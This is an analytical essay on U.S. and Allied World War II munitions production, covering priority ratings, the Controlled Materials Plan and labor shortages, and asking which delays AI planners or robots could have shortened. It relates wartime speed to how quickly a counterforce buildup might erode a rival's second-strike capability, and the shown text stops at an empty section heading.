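# Which Wartime Production Bottlenecks AI Could Relax and Which It Could Not

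## How fast did war production grow, and what counts as a bottleneck?

Mobilization is the shift of a national economy from civilian to military production. The United States mobilized between 1940 and 1944, as automobile factories switched to making military vehicles and the government spent heavily on new plants. At its peak, the country made more munitions (weapons, ammunition, ships, aircraft and other military equipment) than Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union combined. Reaching that peak took more than three years, and officials spent most of that time dealing with shortages, first of factories and machinery, then of metals, and later of parts and workers.

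Much of the work in a mobilization is cognitive labor, such as planning, design, engineering and supervision. AI systems already do some of this work and may come to do most of it. A country could then arm faster than the United States did in the 1940s, but how much faster depends on what caused the delays in that buildup. AI might fix slow or bad planning, but a shortage of steel mills would probably be harder for it to fix. Speed matters most in a buildup of forces able to destroy another state's nuclear weapons, because a fast buildup may not leave that state time to respond.

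### The American record

The War Production Board, which directed American war production from January 1942, measured munitions output by valuing each item at its August 1943 unit cost, so that price changes would not distort comparisons between years. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) reproduces the series: $2.8 billion in 1940, $8.5 billion in 1941, $31.6 billion in 1942, $56.4 billion in 1943 and $61.3 billion in 1944. Output nearly quadrupled in 1942, then grew by 78 percent in 1943 and 9 percent in 1944. Other estimates of war output, which use different prices and cover more than munitions, put growth between 1942 and 1943 lower, at 56 to 68 percent.

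The jump from 1940 to 1941 may be smaller than it looks. *War Production in 1944* (1945), the War Production Board's report to the President, puts output in 1940 at $500 million a month, or $6 billion over a full year. The $2.8 billion figure for 1940 may therefore cover only July to December. In that case, factories in 1941 were producing at about one and a half times the rate of late 1940, rather than three times, and most of the surge came after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

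The defense program began in mid-1940, as France was falling. In May President Roosevelt set up an advisory commission to speed arms contracts and asked for the facilities to build 50,000 planes. American factories delivered nearly twice that many in 1944, though people at the time of his request thought the number unrealistic. Growth stayed modest for the next year and a half. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested the Board's monthly munitions index for breaks in trend and found one in January 1942. The index had climbed by about 0.65 points a month before then. It climbed by about 4.35 points a month from then until December 1943, and afterwards it slipped.

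Production of most categories of munitions peaked in late 1943, though aircraft output rose until March 1944 and ammunition output until January 1945. The general peak came roughly 40 months after the program began, and the steepest growth took just under two years. The peak is weak evidence of a physical ceiling because by mid-1943 planners could see that output would soon be enough for victory, and the armed forces began to cut orders.

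Wartime growth rates were high partly because the economy started with many idle workers and factories. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, by Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, puts unemployment at around 17 percent at the end of the 1930s and describes a great deal of idle industrial capacity. The Federal Reserve indexes it cites show that aircraft output rose 28-fold between 1939 and 1944 and output of explosives and ammunition about 20-fold, while steel output only doubled. Arms output could grow so much faster than steel output because the military took metal that would otherwise have gone to civilian buyers. The War Production Board estimated that military programs used 55 percent of the country's carbon steel and 78 percent of its aluminum in 1944.

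Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, rejects the word "miracle" on similar grounds. Total industrial output grew by 45 percent between 1941 and 1944, compared with 38 percent in peacetime between 1921 and 1924. He attributes the surge in weapons production to the conversion of existing industry and generous government money for new plants. A country that began its buildup near full employment would have less slack to draw on, with or without AI.

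### Growth before and after the shock

Growth rates differed widely between types of munitions. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, compared how fast output of particular goods grew each year before and after a sudden rise in demand. If output multiplies by *m* each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *m* months, so output that grows 2.8x a year doubles about every 8 months.

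| Product | Growth per year before the shock | Doubling time | Growth per year after the shock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft | 1.25x | 37 months | 2.8x | 8 months |
| US tanks | 2.57x | 9 months | 4.47x | 5.5 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32x | 30 months | 1.91x | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0x | no growth | 4.65x | 5.5 months |

The tank figure agrees with Gropman's independent count, in which American output rose from 309 tanks in 1940 to 29,500 in 1943, a 95-fold increase, or about 4.6x a year. But in 1940 the country was making less than one tank a day, and it is easy to multiply a number that small. Synthetic rubber also started from almost nothing. The Soviet Union, which already made tanks in quantity and had lost a great deal of territory to the German invasion, less than doubled its output each year.

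Denain and Rivière find that the shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the cases they consider most comparable to robots today. Rubber lies far outside that range. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, so their figures are a fair baseline for an AI-run buildup to beat. An AI-run buildup here means a mobilization in which AI systems do the cognitive labor and direct the physical work, whether people or robots carry it out.

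A growth rate alone doesn't show what limited it. If fighter output doubled every 8 months, slow design work, a shortage of riveters or a shortage of aluminum could have kept it from growing faster, and AI would help to a very different degree in each case.

### A small factory

Suppose a firm decides to make steel pump housings for warships. Engineers spend 2 months designing the plant and placing the orders. Builders then need 6 months to put up the shed. The lathes take 10 months to arrive. A lathe is a machine tool, a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal parts, including parts of other machines. Meanwhile, new workers train for 3 months at another firm. Fitters need 1 month to install and test the lathes, and after making its first housing the plant takes 4 more months to reach its planned rate.

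The first housing appears 13 months after the decision to add capacity, a delay called the time-to-build. Output then takes another 4 months to reach the planned rate, a period called the ramp-up.

The whole project takes 17 months, the length of its critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another: planning, delivery of the lathes, installation and ramp-up. Building the shed in half the time would not open the plant any sooner, because the lathes would still be missing. If the lathes arrived in 4 months instead of 10, the project would be 4 months shorter rather than 6, because the shed would then take longer than the lathes and join the critical path.

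A bottleneck is the input or step that limits the rate of output at a given moment, so adding more of anything else gains little. If a plant's lathes can cut 100 housings a day, its hardening furnace can treat 130 and its inspectors can check 150, the plant delivers 100 a day once running. Hiring more inspectors would not change that. Doubling the number of lathes would raise output only to 130, because the furnace would then be the bottleneck.

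Bottlenecks shifted in the same way across the American economy. The War Production Board wrote that "the history of war production is the history of the breaking of bottlenecks." By its account, the critical shortages just after the fall of France were of factories and machine tools. As firms installed the tools, they became able to use more metal than the country could produce. Once the metal supply improved, component makers fell behind, and shortages of bearings, valves, small electric motors, diesel engines and crankshafts held up finished weapons at various times. By 1944 the Board reported surpluses of some materials that had once been critical, and labor was the scarce resource. Gropman also calls manpower the major bottleneck late in the war.

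Any gain from AI would be limited by the next constraint on production. Even with perfect planning in 1941, that constraint might have been a plant still a year from opening.

### What thinking could have saved

We can sort the delays by asking whether unlimited, fast, expert thinking would have shortened each one, and by how much, if physical means such as factories, mines and the workforce had stayed the same.

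In the pump-housing plant, an AI might do the 2 months of planning in a week, which saves about 7 weeks because planning lies on the critical path. Ramp-up partly involves finding faults and teaching people, and good advice might halve it, saving 2 more months. The time saved on the lathes is harder to estimate. If they took 3 months to make and the order spent 7 months in a queue, better planning could have shortened the wait only if less urgent customers were ahead in line. If every customer was equally urgent, moving this order forward just makes someone else wait, and the limit is how many lathes the toolmaker can make. Without a gain on the lathes, the project shrinks from 17 months to a little over 13.

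Historians disagree about the same question at the national scale. In the usual account, confused planning caused the slow start, and the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminum from 1943, fixed the problem. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the delay may simply have been the inevitable result of time-to-build. AI planners could have saved a great deal of time if the usual account is correct, but better coordination would have saved little if Landon-Lane and Rockoff are right. Even then, some of the time-to-build was design and engineering work that AI could speed up.

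Most delays have to be broken into parts to see which ones AI could shorten. When officials reviewed the arms programs that were behind schedule in 1944, they found five main causes: too few facilities, too few workers with the right skills, slow deliveries of materials or components, sudden increases in what the military wanted, and new designs. New designs were only partly a problem of thinking. According to the Board, a single design change required new blueprints and revised orders, then new parts, retrained workers and a changeover on the factory floor. An AI could produce the blueprints and orders very quickly, but workers would still have to make the parts.

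Sudden changes in demand are also hard to plan for, since thinking cannot replace information that nobody has. At Tarawa, in the Pacific, landing craft ran aground on coral reefs far from the beach and many men died. The military then doubled its planned output of tracked craft that could climb over reefs. A better planner might have studied the reefs and ordered those craft earlier. Other lessons, such as how well a gun performed against German fortifications, became clear only in combat.

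### Directing people and controlling robots

Which bottlenecks AI could relax also depends on the kind of AI. One kind only thinks and instructs: it designs parts, schedules deliveries and tells a welder what to do next, perhaps through a headset, while people do all the physical work. The other kind also controls robots, so it can do physical work too.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI could speed up physical production, places AI-directed human labor before fully autonomous robot factories because directing people requires advances only in cognitive ability. This first stage could in principle roll out quickly, although regulation and people's ability to adapt would slow it in practice.

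AI that directs people can relax a shortage of skill, up to a point, by helping novices perform more like experts, but it cannot add workers. AI with robots could, but only as many as there are robots already built, and the factories that build robots need lathes, motors and bearings too. Forethought expects that even after someone develops perfect humanoid robots, manufacturers would need years to make millions of them. Each delay therefore needs two estimates, one for AI without robots and one for AI with whatever robots exist by that date. Some delays would remain under both estimates, since concrete cures and steel cools at much the same pace whether people or AI direct the work.

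### Why speed matters to a nuclear-armed state

Counterforce is the use of force against an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This can deter attack, because the attacker must expect a nuclear reply, and states protect it by hiding missile submarines at sea or moving launchers around. To overcome those protections, a rival would need a counterforce fleet with enough submarines, uncrewed vehicles, sensors, missiles and interceptors to find and destroy the other side's nuclear forces or stop the missiles that survive.

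A state that watches a rival build such a fleet can respond by adding warheads, spreading out its launchers or making its submarines harder to find, but these measures also take time. If the fleet takes six years to build and the response takes three, the state keeps its second-strike capability. If the fleet takes eighteen months, the state may conclude that it will soon be unable to retaliate, which gives it a reason to put its weapons on higher alert or even to attack before the fleet is ready. Its safety depends on the gap between the two timetables, and AI could shorten both.

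## How much delay came from poor planning and coordination?

In the summer of 1942 the Maritime Commission, the agency that ordered America's cargo ships, canceled a contract for 200 of them because it could not get enough steel. TIME reported that a Chevrolet axle plant in Detroit had shut down for the same reason, and that Chrysler's tank factory there might stop within weeks. The United States had close to half of the world's steel capacity, but war programs needed more steel than the mills could make, and planning alone could not fix that. But officials also sent steel to the wrong places, and often didn't know where it had gone. How much time AI planners could have saved depends mostly on how much of the delay came from such mistakes.

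### How the priority ratings broke down

Until 1943 the government steered production mainly through priority ratings. Officials graded each war contract, and manufacturers had to fill the higher-graded orders first. The grades ran from A to C, with ten numbered bands in each, so a firm with both an A-1 and an A-5 order would start on the A-1.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe how the priority rating system broke down. An official who gave a contract a low rating risked blame if it finished late, but he risked nothing by giving it a top rating, so officials gradually moved toward rating everything A-1. Contractors could also rate their own orders to suppliers, and they tended to choose A-1 too. Once most orders carried the top grade, suppliers could no longer tell which were urgent. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten new grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added higher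 ones, up to AAA. This was called "priorities inflation" because ratings, like money, lost value as officials issued more of them.

Ratings also took no account of how much metal existed. If a mill could roll 100 tons and held A-1 orders for 150, it could not use the ratings to choose among them. Parts makers with too many top-rated orders had to fill them in the order received. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime agencies, the Navy might therefore get electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while the Army waited for parts it needed at once. Some shipyards held steel they would not be able to use for another 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. In the summer and fall of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines closed briefly because materials stopped arriving.

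The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record a staff study of hoarding from that September. Company inventories had grown faster than sales since 1939. The analyst blamed the armed services' misuse of ratings and military loans that made it easy for contractors to stock up. Nobody knew the full extent of these stocks. TIME reported that by mid-1942 the War Production Board had little idea what had happened to much of the 85 million tons of steel that priorities had covered over the previous year.

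### Why the Production Requirements Plan failed

The Board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan. Each manufacturer reported its war contracts, their ratings and its stocks of raw materials. The Board added up the reports, compared the totals with supply and told each plant how much it could buy. It tried the plan out from December 1941 and made it compulsory for about 10,000 of the larger war contractors in October 1942.

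The reports exposed large excess inventories, and contractors lost the power to rate their own purchases of raw materials. But the Board now had to make decisions for thousands of plants about a long list of materials, including many chemicals. A 1949 history that Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite attributes the failure to too few staff, too little time to organize them, and opponents inside the Board. Large manufacturers and the Army's supply branch attacked the plan as unworkable. The Army also disliked it because it wanted to control the metal that went to its contractors.

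Dividing metal plant by plant also made it hard to produce a weapon's parts in matching quantities. If the Board gave a shipyard 90 percent of the steel it asked for but gave the turbine maker 60 percent, the yard could finish only 60 percent of its planned ships, and the extra hull steel would sit idle. To avoid this, the Board would have needed to know which turbines were for which ships, across every program. In September 1942 the Planning Committee, a small group that advised the Board's chairman, recommended allotting metal by program instead.

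### The feasibility dispute

No method of dividing metal could work well while the armed services were ordering far more than the economy could make. The Planning Committee, chaired by the economist Robert Nathan with Simon Kuznets as head of research, had worked on this problem since its first meeting in February 1942.

The Committee used national income to estimate that the country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, out of a total of $105 to $110 billion, and about $60 billion out of $125 billion in 1943. By its count, the services had already scheduled $47 billion for 1942, though *Full Tide of War* puts the total nearer $60 billion. Kuznets then checked the program against raw materials, factories and labor separately. The Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a book about the dispute, says Kuznets expected shortages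 of copper, zinc, nickel and rubber to make the 1943 program impossible. He also concluded that the armed forces, war plants and civilian employers together wanted more workers than the country had.

*Full Tide of War* explains that ordering more than factories could make slowed them down. A contractor with a large order hires workers and orders machinery, steel and bearings. His suppliers, with more orders than they can fill, start to expand too, and their new buildings and machines use up more of the same steel and labor. Factories also make the easy items first. The Planning Committee found output well above schedule for easy items and well below it for the harder items needed to complete the same weapons. As a result, many finished items could not be used yet.

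By October the services' program for 1943 stood at $97 billion, including items they would not receive in 1942. (*Full Tide of War* gives $115 billion.) Kuznets proposed cutting it to $75 billion. At that total, keeping the full $49 billion for aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would mean cutting everything else from $48 billion to $26 billion. Stacy May, the Board's director of statistics, reported that copper would be 26 percent short and aluminum 14 percent short, which supported the dollar estimates.

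General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization, rejected nearly all of this. He called the data unreliable and said the gaps between Kuznets's estimates were too small to justify changing the goals. He would rather trust the President and officers who knew something about production, he said, than economists and statisticians with no responsibility for it. He wrote that the report should "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men." He had a serious argument on his side, since high targets can push factories to do more than anyone thought possible. The Board agreed that high goals had this effect but replied that impossible ones threw programs out of balance and made the services miss their more important targets.

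The argument lasted about two weeks in the fall. According to HistoryNet, the military conceded that its goals should not far exceed the estimated maximum, and Donald Nelson, the Board's chairman, agreed to the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave the services a large role in allocating metal. The Army's program for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion by November 12, close to what industry delivered that year. Lacey's reviewer says the economists' case implied delaying the invasion of Europe from 1943 to at least 1944.

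The $40 billion forecast for 1942 was close. American industry beat it by about 10 percent, producing roughly $44 billion. If the services really wanted $60 billion, they asked for over a third more than industry could deliver.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board that September, led the design of the new plan. He drew on a British system for allotting steel, and several British advisers flew over to help. The Board announced the plan on November 2, 1942. It covered steel, copper and aluminum, and it worked in five steps:

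1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, told the Board how much of each metal its programs would need. There were seven claimants at first and fourteen by the summer of 1943.
2. The Board compared the requests with its estimate of supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. Each agency cut its programs to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors. Each share came with an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, that showed the program and the month.
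4. Contractors passed parts of their shares to suppliers along with their orders, and those suppliers did the same, until the numbers reached the mills.
5. The mills honored the numbers and reported their shipments to the Board. Cheating was a crime that carried a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

Firms that sold common goods to many different buyers got their metal directly from the Board, because tracing every order would have been too hard.

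The ration tickets were for a quantity of metal rather than a place in line, so officials could not give everyone top priority. The Board also made far fewer decisions, because it set the totals and left the agencies to choose among their own programs and the contractors to deal with their suppliers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore call the plan a retreat from central control, although historians often describe it as America's adoption of central planning.

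The plan did not cover components such as valves, motors and bearings, which by then were often scarcer than metal. The Board tried to schedule these separately. Under its Component Scheduling Plan of June 1943, firms told each supplier which ship or tank its parts were for and when the builder would need them. The Board made this compulsory in September. The following February it simplified the scheme, dropping a class of parts, because the paperwork took too much time.

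The Controlled Materials Plan also started slowly. It ran on a trial basis from April 1943 and became compulsory only in July, eight months after the announcement. Eberstadt's files on the plan deal almost entirely with staffing, because few people experienced in controlling materials would move to Washington.

### Did the plan rescue production?

In his 1951 history, Eliot Janeway credited the plan with winning the war of production. He cited the jump in yearly munitions output between 1942, before the plan, and 1943, when it came into force. Many later historians agreed, and Rockoff lists one of his own earlier books among those that got it wrong.

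Janeway's yearly totals cannot show whether output rose before or after the plan began. Landon-Lane and Rockoff used the Board's monthly index instead. By July 1943, when the plan became compulsory, munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Even if the plan caused all later growth, it would account for only the last 14 percent of peak output.

They also tested whether the trend in output changed when the plan was introduced. They treated each month in turn as a possible turning point and checked whether growth before and after it differed by more than chance would explain. Total munitions output had turning points in January 1942 and December 1943, but none in between. Growth in ammunition output sped up slightly in February 1943, before the plan was in force. Growth slowed for guns in January 1943 and for a miscellaneous category in September 1942. Kuznets's quarterly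 estimates of war output are consistent with this, showing growth of only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

Another of their tests is weaker. They related monthly output growth to the previous month's unemployment and to whether the plan was in force. The result for total munitions suggests that the plan added about 1.2 percentage points of growth a month, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about minus 4.5 to plus 7 points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a useless plan from a very useful one.

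In a case study of the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of labor rose about 12 percent between the time the plan became compulsory and the peak in production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat this gain as the most the plan could have contributed, and think that long production runs explain most of it. In a second case, the office that divided aluminum among aircraft makers overstated its needs and for two quarters avoided the cuts that the plan was supposed to force. Aircraft output kept rising anyway. Metal was becoming less scarce by then. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum production in October, and the mills could have made more if orders had not fallen.

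Their own explanation is the time it took to build plants, together with high profits, which they say drew firms and workers into war production as gold drew people to California in 1849. The timing fits, but they do not test this directly. That would require the start and completion dates of many plants, to see whether output rose as the plants opened. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

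I think they show convincingly that this plan came too late to cause the surge, but their results do not show that the confusion before it did no harm. If hoarding and stopped production lines reduced growth throughout 1942 and early 1943, output would have grown more slowly than it could have, but steadily, and a test for turning points would find none. Similarly, the cuts in the military's program in late 1942 produced no visible jump in output, but they may have prevented a slowdown.

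### How much time the confusion cost

HistoryNet judges that no number of mistakes could have stopped production from growing, but that serious ones could have slowed it and delayed the invasions. It gives no figure. Somervell admitted in 1942 that the Army would probably reach that year's goals three months late, but this is mostly evidence that the goals were too high.

We can roughly estimate the delay from output figures. Munitions output averaged about $2.6 billion a month in 1942 and $4.7 billion a month in 1943, so it was rising by roughly $170 million every month. If bad coordination was costing a tenth of output in mid-1942, factories would otherwise have made $2.9 billion a month, a level they reached a little under two months later. A loss of a twentieth would mean a delay of under one month, and a loss of a fifth would mean just under four.

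Evidence on the size of the loss is thin. Statisticians at the War Manpower Commission, the agency that dealt with labor shortages, thought the country could save 200,000 tons of steel a month, about 3 percent of steel output, by using less in barracks, warehouses and similar buildings. The full loss must have been higher, because it also included hoarded metal, stopped production lines and factories that had no materials when they opened. Nathan wanted to tear down some half-finished plants and reuse the steel. My guess is that the loss was between 5 and 20 percent of output, which implies a delay of one to four months, small compared with the roughly 40 months between the start of the defense program and the general peak in production.

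The estimate leaves out mistakes made before Pearl Harbor, which may have caused more delay. In 1939 a board of businessmen told President Roosevelt that the country did not need more steel or aluminum capacity. By mid-1942 steel capacity had grown only about 10 percent, while most other kinds of war capacity had grown far more. A good forecast in 1940 might have led the government to start new mills much earlier. Because mills take so long to build, this could have saved more time than any improvement in how officials divided steel in 1942. But Roosevelt could move only slowly before the country was at war, and he might not have acted on a better forecast.

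### What AI planners could fix

The basic calculation is simple. For each metal, planners multiply the amount in one unit of each weapon by the number of units they want, then add up the results:

needed metal = (metal per tank × tanks) + (metal per ship × ships) + …

A production program won't work if its total requirements exceed the supply. The hard part in 1942 was getting the numbers. Officials needed a parts list for every weapon, stock figures from thousands of firms and the date each part had to arrive, and all of these changed whenever a design or an order changed. Manufacturers reported on forms, and the Board never had enough people to process them.

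AI systems could do much of this work. They could read contracts and drawings to build the parts lists, question suppliers whose figures look wrong, and redo the schedule every day. The Board simplified its component scheduling because of the paperwork, and the Controlled Materials Plan started late partly because it needed staff. AI could relax both limits. With AI, central planners might even manage the plant-by-plant detail that defeated the Production Requirements Plan.

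Companies already use software to plan their purchases and production, so a mobilization today would probably avoid some of the confusion of 1942 even without AI, and AI would add less than a comparison with 1942 suggests. Nobody has yet shown that AI systems can reliably do this planning for a whole war economy, where many firms keep bad records or have reasons to hide their stocks.

AI could also check early whether a program is feasible, but in 1942 the argument over feasibility took longer than the calculation. The Planning Committee had a good estimate in February, but the Army's program did not settle near a realistic level until November. Doing the analysis in an hour would have saved a few weeks at most. Better analysis might have ended the argument sooner, though. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the Planning Committee, pointed out that yearly supply figures look too favorable because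 they don't show when in the year new supply arrives, and he wanted goals based on monthly schedules and particular bottlenecks. Somervell would have found such schedules harder to dismiss as unreliable. AI could produce them for every major weapon and show a general which of his programs would stall and when.

### What AI planners could not fix

The claimant agencies had good reasons to overstate their needs. For the fourth quarter of 1943 they asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, when the Board expected a supply of about 15.4 million. The Board allotted them 16.7 million, more than it thought the mills would make, apparently to keep pressure on the mills. The agencies then passed only 15.9 million tons on to their main contractors, 3.7 million less than they had requested, although some of that gap came from programs they really did cut.

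If an agency needs 100 tons and expects to get 85 percent of its request, it will ask for about 118. Once other agencies do this, one that requests only what it needs will get too little. An AI planner could catch some of the padding by comparing requests with parts lists, since the steel in a tank is easy to check. Estimating how many spare tanks an army needs, or how much ammunition it will fire next spring, would be much harder. The agencies could also use AI to write more persuasive requests.

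*Coordinating the War Agencies*, another part of the official history, gives the example of deciding whether 100,000 men should build planes, fight in the infantry or grow food for the country's allies, a choice that no calculation can settle. An AI could quickly estimate the results of each option, but the answer also depends on how much the country's leaders value each result, and they often disagreed. Inside the Board, Eberstadt controlled materials and Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, controlled production schedules. Their fight over who ran the industry divisions ended when Nelson forced Eberstadt out in February 1943, before Eberstadt's plan had taken effect. In May, three years after the defense program began, Roosevelt set up the Office of War Mobilization to direct the war agencies on his behalf.

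A government could give an AI system authority to divide materials, but this would work only if the armed services obeyed it. Nelson had broad authority on paper from January 1942, but within a few months he agreed to let the Army and Navy place orders without the Board's prior approval. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think he may have had little choice, since the Board lacked the staff to review so many contracts. AI could have reviewed them, so Nelson might have had less reason to give up that power.

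## How far did shortages of workers and skills limit output?

Officials could move steel from one program to another with a ration ticket, but they had much less power over workers, who could turn down a job, quit or stay home. A country at war can run out of people to hire, have plenty of people but too few toolmakers and welders, or have the right workers in the wrong city. American factories had all three problems at different times, and AI would help with some much more than others.

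### When hands ran short

Census figures cited by Gropman put 8.1 million Americans out of work in 1940, about one in seven of the labor force. Employers could easily find people, but not toolmakers, the machinists who make the dies, gauges and holding devices that other workers use. Learning the trade usually took about four years, and few firms had trained many apprentices during the Depression.

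Over the next three years the spare people disappeared, as figures from the War Production Board show:

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed (millions) | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Armed forces (millions) | 1.6 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| Workers in manufacturing, mining and construction (millions) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| Factory workers leaving their jobs each month, per 100 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
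| Of these, workers who quit | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Between 1941 and 1944 the labor force, counting soldiers, grew by 8.3 million and unemployment fell by 4.2 million, which made 12.5 million more people available. The armed forces took 9.8 million of them, leaving 2.7 million for all civilian jobs, while munitions output rose sevenfold. Most of the people who made the extra weapons must therefore have come from other work, such as building cars, and output per worker rose as well. Women supplied much of the labor force's growth; according to Gropman's figures, the civilian workforce had 5 million more women in 1944 than in 1940.

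The total number of workers began to limit output in 1943, when unemployment fell below 2 percent. Even in 1944, the War Production Board thought the country had roughly enough workers overall but too few with particular skills or in particular plants and towns. The programs it considered most urgent were short 150,000 to 250,000 workers in a typical month, about 1 percent of the people working in manufacturing, mining and construction.

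Even such a small shortage could hold up a lot of production, depending on where it fell. Foundries, which pour the metal castings for engines, trucks and guns, were among the worst cases. The work was hot and dirty, and an unskilled man started at about 65 cents an hour, less than a shipyard or aircraft plant in the same city paid. In 1944 the government approved more than 1,000 wage increases for foundries and forge shops, and the Army sent about 1,100 soldiers back to foundry jobs. Officials also offered the industry several thousand workers from the West Indies, but housing problems and local prejudice kept most foundries from using them. Castings output eventually rose by 20 percent, mainly because each worker produced more.

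### Workers who left or stayed home

In 1943 American factories lost 7.3 of every 100 workers each month. Of those 7.3, 5.2 quit and 0.8 were drafted. At that rate a plant with 1,000 employees had to hire about 880 people a year to stay the same size. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, at times lost half of its workers in a month.

Some of this movement was useful. Most people who left a war job in 1944 took another one, and the War Production Board saw turnover as a way for workers to reach the plants that needed them most. But when a worker left soon after learning to rivet, her employer lost the benefit of that training, and her next employer had to teach her a different job.

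Absence also reduced output. In *Learning by Necessity*, a study of American aircraft plants, Ilzetzki (2023) found that the median plant lost about 5 percent of its working hours to absence at the start of 1943 and about 7 percent by the end of the year. At Boeing, more than a quarter of the workforce missed work the day after Christmas. Women were absent almost twice as often as men, and many had no one to look after their children.

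Employers had lengthened the workweek to make up for missing workers, which made absence worse. The Board surveyed plants that had tried a ten-hour day and found that the extra hours brought less and less output, along with more illness and accidents. It concluded that eight hours a day and 48 hours a week worked best in most industries. Longer hours could still raise output for a while. When tire workers agreed to a seven-day week late in 1944, output of heavy tires reached a record.

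Many workers quit because they could not find anywhere to live. On the West Coast in particular, war plants drew in more people than the towns could house or transport. From September 1943, the Board's policy was to keep new contracts out of areas short of labor when it could, and committees in each area judged where new work should go. There were 5 of these committees that month and 123 by the start of 1945. The Board preferred to move work to the workers because some people, especially women, stopped working altogether when their local job ended.

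The law limited stronger measures. The War Manpower Commission set ceilings on how many people some plants could employ, which steered workers toward more urgent plants but added few to the total. It had no legal power to impose these ceilings on industry in general, so in December 1944 the government threatened to cut off materials to firms that ignored them. President Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944, and the Secretaries of War and the Navy pressed for one that April, but Congress never passed it.

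### Making skilled jobs simpler

Managers who could not hire skilled workers split each craftsman's job into many short tasks and gave each task to one person. Templates showed where to cut or drill. Jigs held the part and guided the tool, which made it hard to drill a hole in the wrong place. Skilled people still had to make the jigs, but one toolmaker's jigs could help dozens of beginners work accurately.

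The published version of *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024) has an appendix of plant histories, including one of Boeing's Seattle plant. Craftsmen who had learned by trial and error built the early B-17 bombers there. After Pearl Harbor, many of them enlisted or became supervisors, and their replacements often left within a year or two. The workforce became less skilled, yet by the end of the war output per hour of labor had risen by 240 percent. Managers had divided the plane into more sections so that more people could work on it at once, and they had arranged for parts to arrive when the line needed them. Capital per worker also rose, by 60 percent, but that explains only part of the gain.

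Ordinary blueprints meant little to workers who had never read one, so in 1941 Douglas Aircraft's Santa Monica plant began drawing parts in three dimensions with sections cut away. Other aircraft makers copied the idea. Output per hour at the plant more than doubled between 1942 and 1945, though nobody can say how much of that gain came from the drawings. The drawings helped beginners in much the same way as an AI system that tells them through a headset which part to pick up and how it fits.

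From 1940 the government's Training Within Industry program ran short courses for foremen in war plants. The best-known course taught them to train workers in four steps: put the worker at ease and find out what he knows, show him the task and explain the reason for each step, have him do it while explaining it back, and then leave him to work but check on him often. Other courses covered better working methods and disputes with staff. The program certified about 1.75 million people.

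In the program's last survey of plants, in 1945, 86 percent reported that output had risen by at least a quarter. This is weak evidence, because managers supplied the figures and the surveys had no comparison group of similar plants without the training. Output was also rising for other reasons, such as practice and new machines. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022) makes a fairer comparison, between applicant firms that received the training and those that did not. It finds gains in sales and productivity that lasted for years, so the program probably helped, though its own surveys cannot show by how much.

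Pay also affected output. Firms that tied wages to output reported to the government that output per hour rose about 40 percent in the first 90 days, while wages rose 15 to 20 percent. About a million workers joined such plans in 1944. The same warnings apply, since the firms chose to take part and reported their own results, but the figures suggest that many workers had been producing well below what they could.

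### Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain ran short of people before the United States did. It began to conscript unmarried women in December 1941, and Gropman reports that about 2.5 million women joined its workforce during the war. From late 1942 the government planned mainly through a manpower budget, which allocated people much as the Controlled Materials Plan allocated metal. The War Cabinet decided which services and ministries would get fewer people than they had asked for. A bigger army then meant fewer aircraft workers, and ministers had to choose openly between the two.

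The national output figures that Gropman reproduces are consistent with such a ceiling. Britain's production of combat munitions, valued in American prices, rose from $6.5 billion in 1941 to $9 billion in 1942 and $11 billion in 1943, but did not rise in 1944. American production rose from $38 billion to $42 billion between 1943 and 1944. Other causes, including cuts in orders, may have contributed to the British plateau.

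In the Soviet Union the army and the factories competed for the same people under much worse conditions. After the German invasion, the economy produced 30 percent less in 1942 than in 1941, but munitions output rose by about a third, from $8.5 billion to $11.5 billion. The government could do this only by taking workers and materials from almost everything else. By 1943 the war used 76 percent of national income, and allies supplied part of that. American trucks and tinned food saved the Soviet labor needed to make them.

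Soviet and British factories also needed far more labor for each weapon than American ones. Gropman cites estimates that in 1944 an hour of work in munitions plants produced 39 percent as much in the Soviet Union, and 41 percent as much in Britain, as in the United States. Better methods could have saved many workers in both countries. Britain had strong reasons to copy American practice, and its engineers spoke the same language, but most of the gap remained after five years of war. Some of it came from differences in machines and scale and from bombing, which better instructions would not have changed.

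### What aircraft plants did under pressure

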